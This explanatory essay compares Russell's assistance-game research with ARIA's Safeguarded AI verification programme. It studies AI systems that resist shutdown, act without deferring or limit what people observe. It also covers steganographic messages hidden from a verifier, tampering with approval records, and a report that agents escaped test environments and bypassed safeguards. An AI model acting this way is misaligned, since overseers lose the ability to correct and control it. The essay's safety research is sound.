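# Stuart Russell's provably beneficial AI and the guarantees sought by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

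## How Russell's research and ARIA's programme are connected

The research of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, aims for provably beneficial AI, meaning machines for which a theorem shows, under stated assumptions, that people are better off with them than without them. The Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, aims for mathematical proofs that a system stays within limits people have set in advance. These proofs hold relative to a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. In May 2024 Russell, the programme's founder David Dalrymple and fifteen other researchers published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The paper treats the two efforts as members of one family, but the theorems they aim for are different.

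### The problem they share

Designers usually give a machine its objective as a *reward*, a number that a formula assigns to whatever happens. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the machine does in every situation it may meet, and the machine searches for the one that collects the most reward on average. But people want the machine to satisfy their *preferences*, their rankings of possible futures, which nobody has written down in full. Let R be the reward in the code and U the real worth of an outcome to the people concerned. The machine finds the policy that is best by R, but maximising R does not guarantee that this policy is good by U.

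Russell (2022) gives social media as his first example in *CHAI Progress Report*. The systems that choose what people read and watch maximise a fixed objective such as "engagement", and Russell holds that this has pushed users towards extremes, eroded civility and arguably put political stability at risk. Social scientists dispute the size of the effect, but regardless of its size, a formula that counts clicks favours whatever produces them.

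The gap matters more as machines become more capable. Dalrymple and colleagues explain this with Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a proxy for harm may track real harm well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it as soon as a strong optimiser targets the proxy. They add that even if the designers wrote down the right goal, a system that learns from human approval might score highest by taking control of whatever records the approval.

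The usual safeguard is testing. Developers and hired attackers ("red-teamers") try to provoke bad behaviour before release, and the developer fixes what they find. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this uncovers real faults, but object that testers who find none may have missed some. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its public release. Even a very long test supports only a weak conclusion. If an autonomous car covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, Dalrymple and colleagues would infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that averages exactly one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of finishing the test without one. The estimate also depends on road conditions during the test, and no longer applies if other drivers get used to autonomous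 cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

Researchers at Russell's own centre beat programs that play the board game Go better than any human, using what Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, calls "a silly strategy that no human would fall for". The programs had already passed what looks like a severe test by outplaying humans. Newer systems have failed in other ways. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

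Dalrymple and colleagues find hope in the history of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison makes their case look somewhat stronger than it is, because hackers deliberately look for whatever engineers left out of their calculations, and a capable AI system might too, which is not a problem with wind and traffic.

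### The two institutions

Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016. The university research group is funded mainly by donations, and by Russell's count in 2022 it had nine faculty investigators and roughly 25 doctoral students, with branches at Michigan and Cornell. Its declared aim is to turn AI research as a whole "towards provably beneficial systems". Its central proposal is to build machines that are aware they do not know what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence of it. CHAI models this mathematically as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one reward but only the person knows what it is. Russell claims that such machines are provably beneficial "under some conditions".

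In 2023 Russell went further, writing that it is not enough for a system to appear to work. Someone has to be able to prove that it will hold up in many different situations, including unexpected ones. CHAI had already held a workshop on "provably safe and beneficial AI" in October 2022, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. The 51 attendees included specialists in formal methods, control theory and safety engineering, fields much closer to ARIA's later programme than to the theory of assistance games. People at CHAI were therefore interested in using proofs to check AI systems before Russell and Dalrymple wrote anything together.

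ARIA, by contrast, runs programmes of limited length, each under a director, and pays outside teams to do the research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the programme's budget as £59m. Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad" and had earlier co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, launched the programme after spending years working out how mathematics might guarantee that an AI system is trustworthy. He has since become its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it since before its official start, succeeded him as Programme Director. In May 2026 she signed the second version of the programme's founding document. According to that document, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has been running since mid-2024 and is due to end at the close of 2027. Its first plan centred on a gatekeeper, a checking layer that lets an AI's output through only if it is verified.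 The programme now focuses on tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs, with cybersecurity as the first use.

### How the joint paper came about

Four of the paper's authors attended the British government's international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They were Russell, Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In their acknowledgements they thank the UK AI Safety Institute for hosting the event, where they "obtained common knowledge" of how similar their safety agendas were, and they name this as a key cause of the paper. Common knowledge is a technical term for a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows the others know, and so on. One or more of the four may therefore have noticed the similarity before they established it together at Bletchley.

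The paper lists Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, then at Oxford, as its lead drafters and authors. Russell is one of six core authors, with Bengio, Tegmark, Sanjit Seshia, Steve Omohundro and Christian Szegedy. Ammann is one of nine contributing authors, and she and Ben Goldhaber led the project's coordination. Russell has therefore put his name to the general position, but the text is mainly the work of Dalrymple and Skalse, so each sentence can't necessarily be taken as a statement of Russell's own programme.

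"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" describes its purpose as identifying a convergence between existing approaches, and it does not set out a plan for joint work. It lists seven publications as central examples, including one by Russell and one by Dalrymple. The paper coined the name "guaranteed safe AI" for this family of approaches, which use a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give a quantitative safety guarantee. It does not claim that this three-part design is new, and says that the first system to separate the parts was arguably the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961.

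There is little available evidence that Russell has a formal tie to ARIA's programme, and co-authorship alone does not make him a member. Neither he nor CHAI appears in ARIA's list of 22 theory projects for *Safeguarded AI*. However, ARIA (2024) announced that the theory teams included expertise from institutions in Tallinn, Pisa and Berkeley, and did not name the one in Berkeley. It may have meant the Topos Institute, a mathematics institute there whose British sister organisation has a project on the list, rather than CHAI. The list covers only theory, so it cannot rule out a grant or an advisory role elsewhere in the programme.

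Personal links are easier to find. Alessandro Abate of Oxford, a contributing author of the 2024 paper, leads a theory project on the formal certification of AI agents, which ARIA's *Funded projects* page still listed as active in September 2026. Abate and Skalse had already worked with Russell on a 2023 paper about how precisely data on a person's behaviour can identify the reward behind it. This question is part of Russell's research, in which an AI assistant has to learn what a person wants.

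### What a proof about a machine is

*Formal verification* means proving, by an argument that a computer can check step by step, that a system meets a specification, an exact statement of the behaviour people require. For a login screen, the specification might be that nobody gets in without the correct password. A tester can try wrong passwords, but there are about 5 × 10²³ possible passwords of twelve keyboard characters, and trying them all at a billion per second would take some 15 million years. A proof instead shows from the program's logic that only one path leads to the instruction that opens the account, and that the program takes this path only when the password matches. The result covers every input, including those that no tester would think of.

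But it covers them only for a mathematical model of the machine. A bit in the computer's memory is 0 for "locked" and 1 for "open", and the proof assumes that this bit changes only when the program writes to it. In real memory chips, bits can also change through a fault called RowHammer, in which a program reads one row of memory cells so often and so fast that electrical disturbance flips bits in the neighbouring row. An attacker who flips the right bit may get in without a password. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware. The theorem is still correct after such an attack, because it has the form "if the memory behaves as described, then nobody gets in without the password", and the attacker has made the condition false.

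A thief who reads the password off a note on the desk exploits a different weakness. Every assumption about the hardware holds and the program meets its specification, but the wrong person gets into the account because the specification concerned passwords, while the owner cared about who was using them. This is another example of the gap between R and U, and no proof can close it here.

Doubt about the assumptions can itself enter the calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. Take a specification that covers n steps of a system's operation, and suppose that the world model, the mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If someone has proved that the system meets the specification relative to the model, then one should believe that it will meet it in the real world with a probability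 of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a thousand, that gives about 90% for 100 steps and less than 14% for 2,000. The proof is equally valid in both cases, and only the part of its conclusion about the world is weaker for 2,000 steps. The bound is also only as reliable as the value used for ε, which has to come from observation or judgement.

Dalrymple and colleagues have an answer for sceptics who think proofs about AI are of little use outside mathematics. They argue that every method of making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a fair reply when comparing methods. The tester of the autonomous car also assumes that next year's traffic will resemble this year's, and may never write it down. A regulator can challenge an assumption that a developer has written down. But writing an assumption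 down does not make it true, and for a system that deals with people or a whole economy, the list of assumptions may be long and hard to check.

Conditional proofs have worked well where engineers can check them. Ammann cites a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which red teams mounted sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Formally verified components, such as the small operating-system core seL4, withstood the attacks. She says the obstacle has been the effort of proving, which scaled badly with the size of the system.

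Russell's research and ARIA's programme both make conditional claims. Russell's "under some conditions" refers largely to how people choose and what their choices reveal about their preferences. For its cybersecurity projects, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions" (a threat model describes what an attacker can and cannot do). Ammann acknowledges that even a theorem in the programme's own database will be true only if the proof-checking software and its axioms are sound. She expects AI to do most of the work of finding proofs, leaving people to audit the specifications and assumptions.

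## What Russell means by provably beneficial AI

Russell calls the practice of giving machines a fixed objective the "standard model". He thinks the field borrowed it from a definition of human intelligence, under which people act intelligently when they do what they expect will achieve their objectives. In his view, this definition suits people because they are entitled to their own objectives, but machines have no such entitlement and should pursue ours.

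*Human Compatible* (2019) replaces the standard model with three principles, which Russell restates in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is how people behave.

AI researchers have worked with uncertainty about the state of the world since the 1980s, but most went on treating the objective as known. That is harmless if the machine can never learn more about the objective. If an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −4 to someone, the machine can simply treat it as worth +3. But if the machine can ask first, it can act only when the action is worth +10, which raises the average value to +5. Russell's approach depends on this gain from learning about the objective.

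### The assistance game

At each step of an assistance game the world is in some state s, the person takes an action a_H and the assistant (the robot, in older papers) takes an action a_A. The two actions determine how likely each next state is, and the shared reward is

R(s, a_H, a_A; θ),

where θ is a parameter describing what the person wants. In a building task, θ might be the finished house. The assistant cannot see θ. It has only a prior, meaning a probability for each possible θ before play begins, and revises it by Bayes' rule as it watches the person. Both try to maximise the total reward they can expect over the game, usually with later rewards counting for less.

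Russell had earlier worked on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers someone's reward from their behaviour while that person acts as if alone. In an assistance game, the person knows that the assistant is learning, and may act slightly inefficiently to teach it more. In his 2017 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell says that under the best strategies the assistant has a reason to ask before acting and the person has a reason to teach.

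Russell also argues there that such an assistant would have no reason to take control of whatever records people's approval. Approval is only evidence about θ, so tampering with the record would earn the assistant no reward and deprive it of information.

### The theorem he wants

The slides propose defining a formal problem F, assuming that the machine solves F arbitrarily well, proving that the person is better off with the machine, and then making F more realistic step by step. This method is attractive because, if F is the right problem, greater capability no longer undermines the result but brings the machine closer to what the theorem assumes.

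According to Russell's essay, under a basic version of the theorem, an assistant that solves an assistance game never leaves the person worse off on average, given certain assumptions about the assistant's prior. One assumption concerns the prior's *support*, the set of preferences to which it gives nonzero probability. If the true θ lies outside that set, the assistant cannot learn it from any amount of evidence.

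*Human Compatible* sketches something more ambitious, a theorem that would start from a machine's components, their connections and their learning algorithms. It would show that the machine's behaviour is, with very high probability, very close in value to the best achievable by any machine with the same computing and physical powers. It should hold however capable the components become. Russell settles for near-optimal behaviour because exactly optimal behaviour is almost certainly too hard to compute, and for "very high probability" because a stronger guarantee is rarely possible for a machine that learns. He concedes that nobody is near proving such a theorem for really intelligent machines in the real world.

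The slides compare life with the machine to life without it, while the book compares the machine to the best possible one. A machine could easily meet the slides' standard and still fall far short of the book's.

### Why an unsure machine would accept an off switch

The best-known result about assistance games concerns whether a machine will let a person switch it off. Russell argues that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analyses when an assistant would leave its switch alone. The assistant is considering one action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, it can announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

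Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the person knows which case holds and never errs, they will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The difference of 4 is the loss that the switch prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a fully rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the action could be good or bad, even if it is nearly sure the action is good. But the switch helps only if a press is evidence that the action is bad. If lightning were as likely to hit the switch when the action is good as when it is bad, the assistant would gain nothing by leaving it exposed.

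People do err. Let e be the probability that the person makes the wrong choice, whichever case holds. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which beats 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the assistant becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10e, so waiting pays only if e is below 0.05. In general, an assistant that thinks the action more likely good than bad, with probability p, should wait only if e is less than 1 − p. It defers to people who are less likely to be wrong than it is.

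A machine should not always let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also warn designers against making an assistant less certain than the evidence warrants just so that it defers, because this makes it less useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds the same pattern in a different model. The machine never disables the switch if the person is fully rational, but if the person is not, it must be uncertain to leave the switch alone.

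### Whether deference lasts

As the assistant learns, its confidence should rise and its reason to defer should shrink. That does no harm unless the assistant is confident and wrong. If it really is right 95% of the time and the person errs 10% of the time, acting gives the person 9 and waiting gives only 8.5.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to the whole approach. An uncertain machine could also avoid being switched off, learn everything it can about human preferences, and then act on them without deferring. In the example above, suppose the assistant could disable the switch, then watch the person, without any loss of value, until it knows for certain whether the action is good. That plan is worth 6, the same as waiting for a person who never errs and more than the 5 it gets by waiting for one who errs 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues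 had themselves noticed this gap in their proof, which assumes that the person's decision about the switch is the only source of information.

If the machine's learning led to the right answer, people would lose little. Arbital claims that every prior anyone currently knows how to write down would probably lead the machine to an objective far from what people value, even after it had seen all the evidence. A capable machine could foresee which objective it would end up with, and would resist being switched off just as if it had had a fixed, wrong objective from the start.

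Russell replied in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post containing his exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who defended the objection. Russell said his machine would start with a weak prior and converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. People might want to stop it even from observing, for instance if it was blocking a railway line, so it would ask permission to keep observing unless it was sure of the answer. He also argued that it could become certain of something terrible only if its prior assigned the truth zero probability. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain of anything.

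Russell added that a machine whose prior missed the truth slightly would still do far more for people than they could do unaided. But he defined "slightly" by the outcome, as people getting at least 99.9% of what the correct objective would have given them. This assumes that a nearly correct objective leads to a nearly correct outcome, which Yudkowsky disputes.

A programming mistake can also make a prior exclude the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyses an assistant choosing between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky path is worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the assistant's code makes it compute 2 + 52θ instead, giving 2 or 54. It then takes the risky path whatever the person says, because an order to shut down can only change its estimate of θ, and it calculates that the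 risky path is better for either value. In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, θ is 1 and the person loses 50, which outweighs anything they can gain in the other 95%. The off-switch theorem does not apply because it requires the assistant's beliefs about θ to be correct given the evidence.

A broader prior that allowed for sign errors would let the assistant treat the shutdown order as evidence that such an error had occurred. Carey responds that a machine cannot reason over everything that might have gone wrong in its own design, and that an off switch exists for mistakes nobody foresaw. When the assistant obeyed shutdown orders automatically, the expected loss became a gain of 0.9, but the loss returned if the assistant could avoid situations in which the order would reach it. Carey would rather rely on one small verified module than on an entire prior being right. The objection means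 that designers cannot rely on uncertainty to protect against a badly chosen prior, though it does not refute Russell's theorem.

Even when the prior includes the truth, correction may come too late. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a game in which a person and an assistant have stacked two blocks and will place one more each. Target A needs both remaining blocks beside the stack, and target B needs one beside it and one on top. The person wants A and puts a block beside the stack. Under ordinary inference, the assistant assumes that people act as if they were building alone. Someone building A would certainly have made this move, and someone building B would have made it half the time. If the assistant's belief in A was b, it therefore rises to

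2b / (1 + b).

Starting from 0.3, that gives only 0.46, so the assistant puts its block on top and completes B. Putting the first block on top would have ruled out A anyway. Whenever the assistant begins more than two-thirds sure of B, the person cannot stop it from completing B.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method has the assistant assume that the person chose the move knowing how it would be read. Someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side now identifies A, whatever the assistant believed before. They prove the method optimal for "action-separable" games, where each goal has moves that point to it alone and the person loses nothing by making them. If one move is best for several goals, the proof does not apply. The method also requires people to consider how the assistant will read their moves. If someone who wants B puts the first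 block at the side, which is sensible when building alone, the assistant will build towards A.

### When the person cannot see everything

The off-switch theorem assumes that the person knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

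| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant's best strategy is therefore to act without consulting a perfectly rational person half the time.

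This assistant makes the person better off by deferring less. Being beneficial and being *corrigible* (letting people correct it or switch it off) are therefore separate properties, and proving one does not prove the other. Garber and colleagues show that simple remedies can make the assistant defer less often, including giving the person more information, giving the assistant less, or adding a limited channel for messages. But if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the person. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the assistant a small set of separate reward functions, which guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of the game.

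An assistant may even have reason to limit what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, again including Russell, 2024) proves that the best assistant must sometimes choose an action that leaves the person less informed, even though another action would have the same effect on the world. It may do this to signal something it knows or to learn what the person prefers. It may also withhold details from someone who makes more mistakes with full information. When the person plays optimally, there is always an equally good pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole hides nothing, but those strategies may require signals that no real person would think of using.

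### What researchers can prove and measure so far

The results above describe ideal strategies but do not give a practical way to find them. When both sides have private information, finding the best pair of strategies is in general NEXP-hard, so computing time can grow at least exponentially with the size of the game. In July 2026 Russell and four Berkeley colleagues published the first efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games that come with a proof.

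In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a game of T rounds. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, then responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Even with ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies, too many to check one by one.

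The way round this is to treat the assistant's policy as a menu. It fixes a response to each action the person might take, and the person picks the pair of action and response that best suits their preference. The more items a menu already has, the less a new one adds, and for problems with such diminishing returns, efficient algorithms can guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that over T rounds the person and the assistant can learn separately and earn at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight, minus a regret of order T^(3/4). Since T^(3/4) grows more slowly than T, the average reward per round approaches at least 63% of the best. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person communicate a new policy to the assistant through their actions, the regret falls to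 order T^(1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and few complexity theorists expect that to be true.

The guarantee may be uninformative for a long time. The regret bound also grows with the number of actions. With ten actions each, it is roughly 100 × T^(3/4) over T rounds, even with the unstated constant set to 1 and the logarithm left out. It falls below 63% of T only after more than 600 million rounds. The algorithms may do much better in practice, and the authors say this part of the bound may be loose.

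Nor is this yet the theorem in Russell's slides. Someone who could earn 80% of the best joint reward with an idle assistant is not provably better off with a guarantee of 63%. The assumptions are also demanding:

- There are finitely many preferences and actions.
- The sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, which excludes an assistant that changes what people want, as Russell says social media algorithms do.
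- The assistant observes the true reward after every round, although Russell's starting point was that nobody can write that reward down.
- The person follows a prescribed learning algorithm too.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) study a far larger assistance game, but without proving results about it. Their assistant helps someone build a house in an environment based on the video game Minecraft, without being told which house the person wants. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. The system extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, with a neural network that predicts the person's goal and next actions, and it uses these predictions to plan.

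In simulation, the assistant placed about 26% of the house and saved its simulated partner around 65 of 245 actions. A baseline trained to imitate a human helper placed about 3%. Real participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the baseline and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when building alone. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the other misplaced ones.

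These are averages over houses and players similar to those the team prepared for. The team trained the assistant with a simulated person based on recordings of just five people, and there is no bound on how badly the assistant might do with someone who builds differently. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a variant of a simpler learning method that rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They note that this might give the assistant an incentive to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

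## What ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme means by a guarantee

In ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, a guarantee is a proof that an AI system keeps the chance of harm below an agreed limit. Operators may give the system any goal, provided someone has proved that it stays within that limit. This doesn't require a full account of what people want, just as engineers can design a dam to limit the chance of a flood, which nobody wants, without knowing everything else that people downstream want.

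In its first thesis, from early 2024, ARIA asked for a guarantee that the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones. A finite set of tests cannot establish this for the whole family.

### The formal definition

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as a combination of four things. An AI that controls a reservoir's sluice gate can illustrate the definition. It reads the water level every hour and tries to store as much water as it can without an overflow.

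- The policy π takes everything the AI has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible action. Here it turns past readings and gate settings into the next setting.
- The world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI observes.
- The specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. Here it could be the lowest probability, across all the distributions in the set, that the water never overflows.
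- The verifier V computes or estimates that number, and may return a range if it cannot find the exact value.

The system qualifies if the verifier's score lies in a permissible set, such as the range from 0.9999 to 1. Because the score has a maximum, a system can satisfy the specification completely and gains nothing by optimizing further.

The world model returns a set of distributions so that it can express Knightian uncertainty, which no single probability captures. Engineers who know the river well might say that in any hour the level has a 1/3 probability of rising one step and a 2/3 probability of falling one. If they know it less well, they might say only that the chance of a rise is between 25% and 40% and may change from hour to hour. The policy then has to pass for every value in that range, and nobody has to guess which value is most likely.

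The formal definition does not require the model m to be true. Dalrymple and colleagues include that requirement in an informal version, which says the model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too many possible effects. Most of the dispute about the programme concerns whether anyone can meet this requirement.

Writing the specification ψ is also hard. ARIA's example compares two runs of the same world model under the same chance events, one with the AI in control and a baseline in which it does nothing. The probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed in the baseline must be below 10⁻⁴. Harm from a storm that would have hurt people anyway therefore doesn't count against the AI. But the protection this gives depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means. If it means that nobody operates the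 sluice gate, the valley floods in the baseline, and the AI could flood it too without violating the specification.

### From estimates to proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. They hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing. At levels 6 and 7, the verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and at level 8 it also reports how much it has left uncovered when it stops. Level 9 is a *sound bound*, meaning the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, is never higher than the verifier's figure.

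Ammann gives examples of guarantees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). One proof might show that two subsystems never run at the same time. Another might show that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. A weaker proof might show only that an estimate will settle on a valid bound given enough computing time. She concedes that nobody can fully trust the estimate at any given moment, because the computation may have missed a whole class of outcomes. This still meets the definition of a guarantee, so the term covers results of very different strength.

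A certificate for the reservoir shows how a sound bound works. Give the water a score of 2⁻ᵏ when it is k steps below the brim, so that the score is 1 at the brim and halves with each step down. If the level rises with probability 1/3, the score doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3. On average, an hour multiplies it by

2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1.

The score therefore never rises on average. If the chance of ever overflowing exceeded the current score, the average future score would exceed it too, which is impossible. From 14 steps below the brim, this chance is at most 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.00006, which meets a limit of 10⁻⁴.

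Anyone can check this certificate with one line of arithmetic, without knowing how it was found, so ARIA is willing to let AI systems it does not trust search for certificates. No person could write down a suitable score for a power grid controlled by a neural network, but ARIA expects that a second neural network could learn one and that a small, trusted program could check it.

The engineers who are less certain have to leave more room below the brim. If the chance of a rise may be anything from 25% to 40%, the score of 2⁻ᵏ no longer works, because at 40% it grows by a tenth every hour on average. A score of 1.5⁻ᵏ works across the whole range, but it only falls below 10⁻⁴ at 23 steps from the brim. The guarantee is as strong as before, but the operators have to keep the water nine steps lower.

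### When the model is wrong

Suppose the engineers were sure that the chance of a rise was 1/3, but it was really 40%. The certificate would give an overflow risk of at most 0.006% from 14 steps below the brim, but the true risk would be about 0.34%, more than fifty times higher.

The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound from Dalrymple and colleagues gives a probability of avoiding harm over 1,000 steps of about 37% when the model's error rate per step, ε, is 0.001, and 99.9% when it is 0.000001. The actual probability may be higher, since a modelling error does not always lead to harm.

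Multiplying the probabilities for each step is valid only if ε holds at each step given that the model has been right so far. A model that is certain to fail exactly once in 1,000 steps, at a random step, has a 0.001 chance of failing at any given step. Its chance of getting through all 1,000 steps without failing is zero, but multiplying would give about 37%.

Long periods of operation require a very small ε. A controller that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps a year, and 99.9% confidence over that year requires an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Nobody could establish this by watching for errors, because it corresponds to one error in a thousand years. Engineers also cannot safely assume that an error rate measured in ordinary operation will hold when a capable AI is looking for high-scoring plans, since some plans may score highly because the model is wrong about them.

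Dalrymple and colleagues propose that each verification of the AI cover only a short period. When the period ends, the operators would move the system to a safe state unless they could verify it again. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but they reduce the accumulated risk of model error only if someone also uses the time to find and correct the errors.

They also want software that monitors the running system for signs that the model is inaccurate, and a simpler backup controller that can take over. In a version Ammann describes, the verifier checks a step or two ahead that the backup could still bring the system back to safety. Only the backup then needs a proof of long-term safety, not the advanced AI. In the reservoir example, the AI could choose any gate setting as long as opening the gate fully two hours later would still prevent an overflow.

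### The gatekeeper plan

ARIA's original plan was to have frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, help build their own safeguards. Some would work with experts on the world model and the specification, and people would review every change. Others would search for proofs. A training process would turn a powerful model into a controller that the verifier could check, and the gatekeeper would allow its deployment only with a valid certificate. ARIA intended to keep the models that helped with the world model at roughly human level, while the AI subject to the gatekeeper could be far more capable.

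A very capable AI might hide a harmful message in the details of a plan that meets the specification. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the plan is the only one that solves the problem. The AI can then only give the plan or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. But most practical problems have many acceptable solutions, so this requirement would exclude a lot of useful work. Ammann also suggests that the verifier could accept a looser limit on the AI's choice, which would exclude less.

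ARIA aimed to demonstrate the whole system in at least one area where full use would be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, running clinical trials or allocating mobile-phone frequencies. The AI had to meet the safety limit and outperform existing operations. ARIA also hoped for a worldwide agreement to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. It reasoned that companies and governments might keep to such an agreement if the work took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

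### What replaced it

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18m machine-learning strand that was to develop the AI for this workflow, and moved the money to the programme's tools. Dalrymple explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that AI would soon gain many of the skills the strand would have funded anyway. He had also come to think that ARIA would probably select none of the applicants.

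ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for AI in physical systems such as grids. It had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but says that progress in frontier AI has proved this wrong. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI behind it, so it is much less useful if anyone can get a similar AI without one. In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It now wants to make society harder to attack, whoever controls the AI.

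The 2024 plan was to prove something about what an AI would do in the world. The first projects under the new plan are instead to prove things about software that AI helps to write, and the AI itself can remain unverified. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose operators increasingly use the internet for signals that once travelled over dedicated wires. A proof might show that the firewall blocks every message from an unauthorised sender, assuming the hardware works and the attacker cannot break the encryption.

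For software, the same three components are smaller. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI translates a program from one language to another. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to lack certain kinds of security flaw. The world model describes the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. Writing these down is far easier than describing a river or an economy, which makes software a sensible place to start.

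The programme is also building a shared language for many kinds of models, and a database that AI agents can work on in parallel. The database can reject new entries that lack a proof. ARIA still hopes to move on to hardware, energy and transport as the tools improve. It relies on AI agents remaining reasonably steerable, and it funds separate work on how people should choose specifications.

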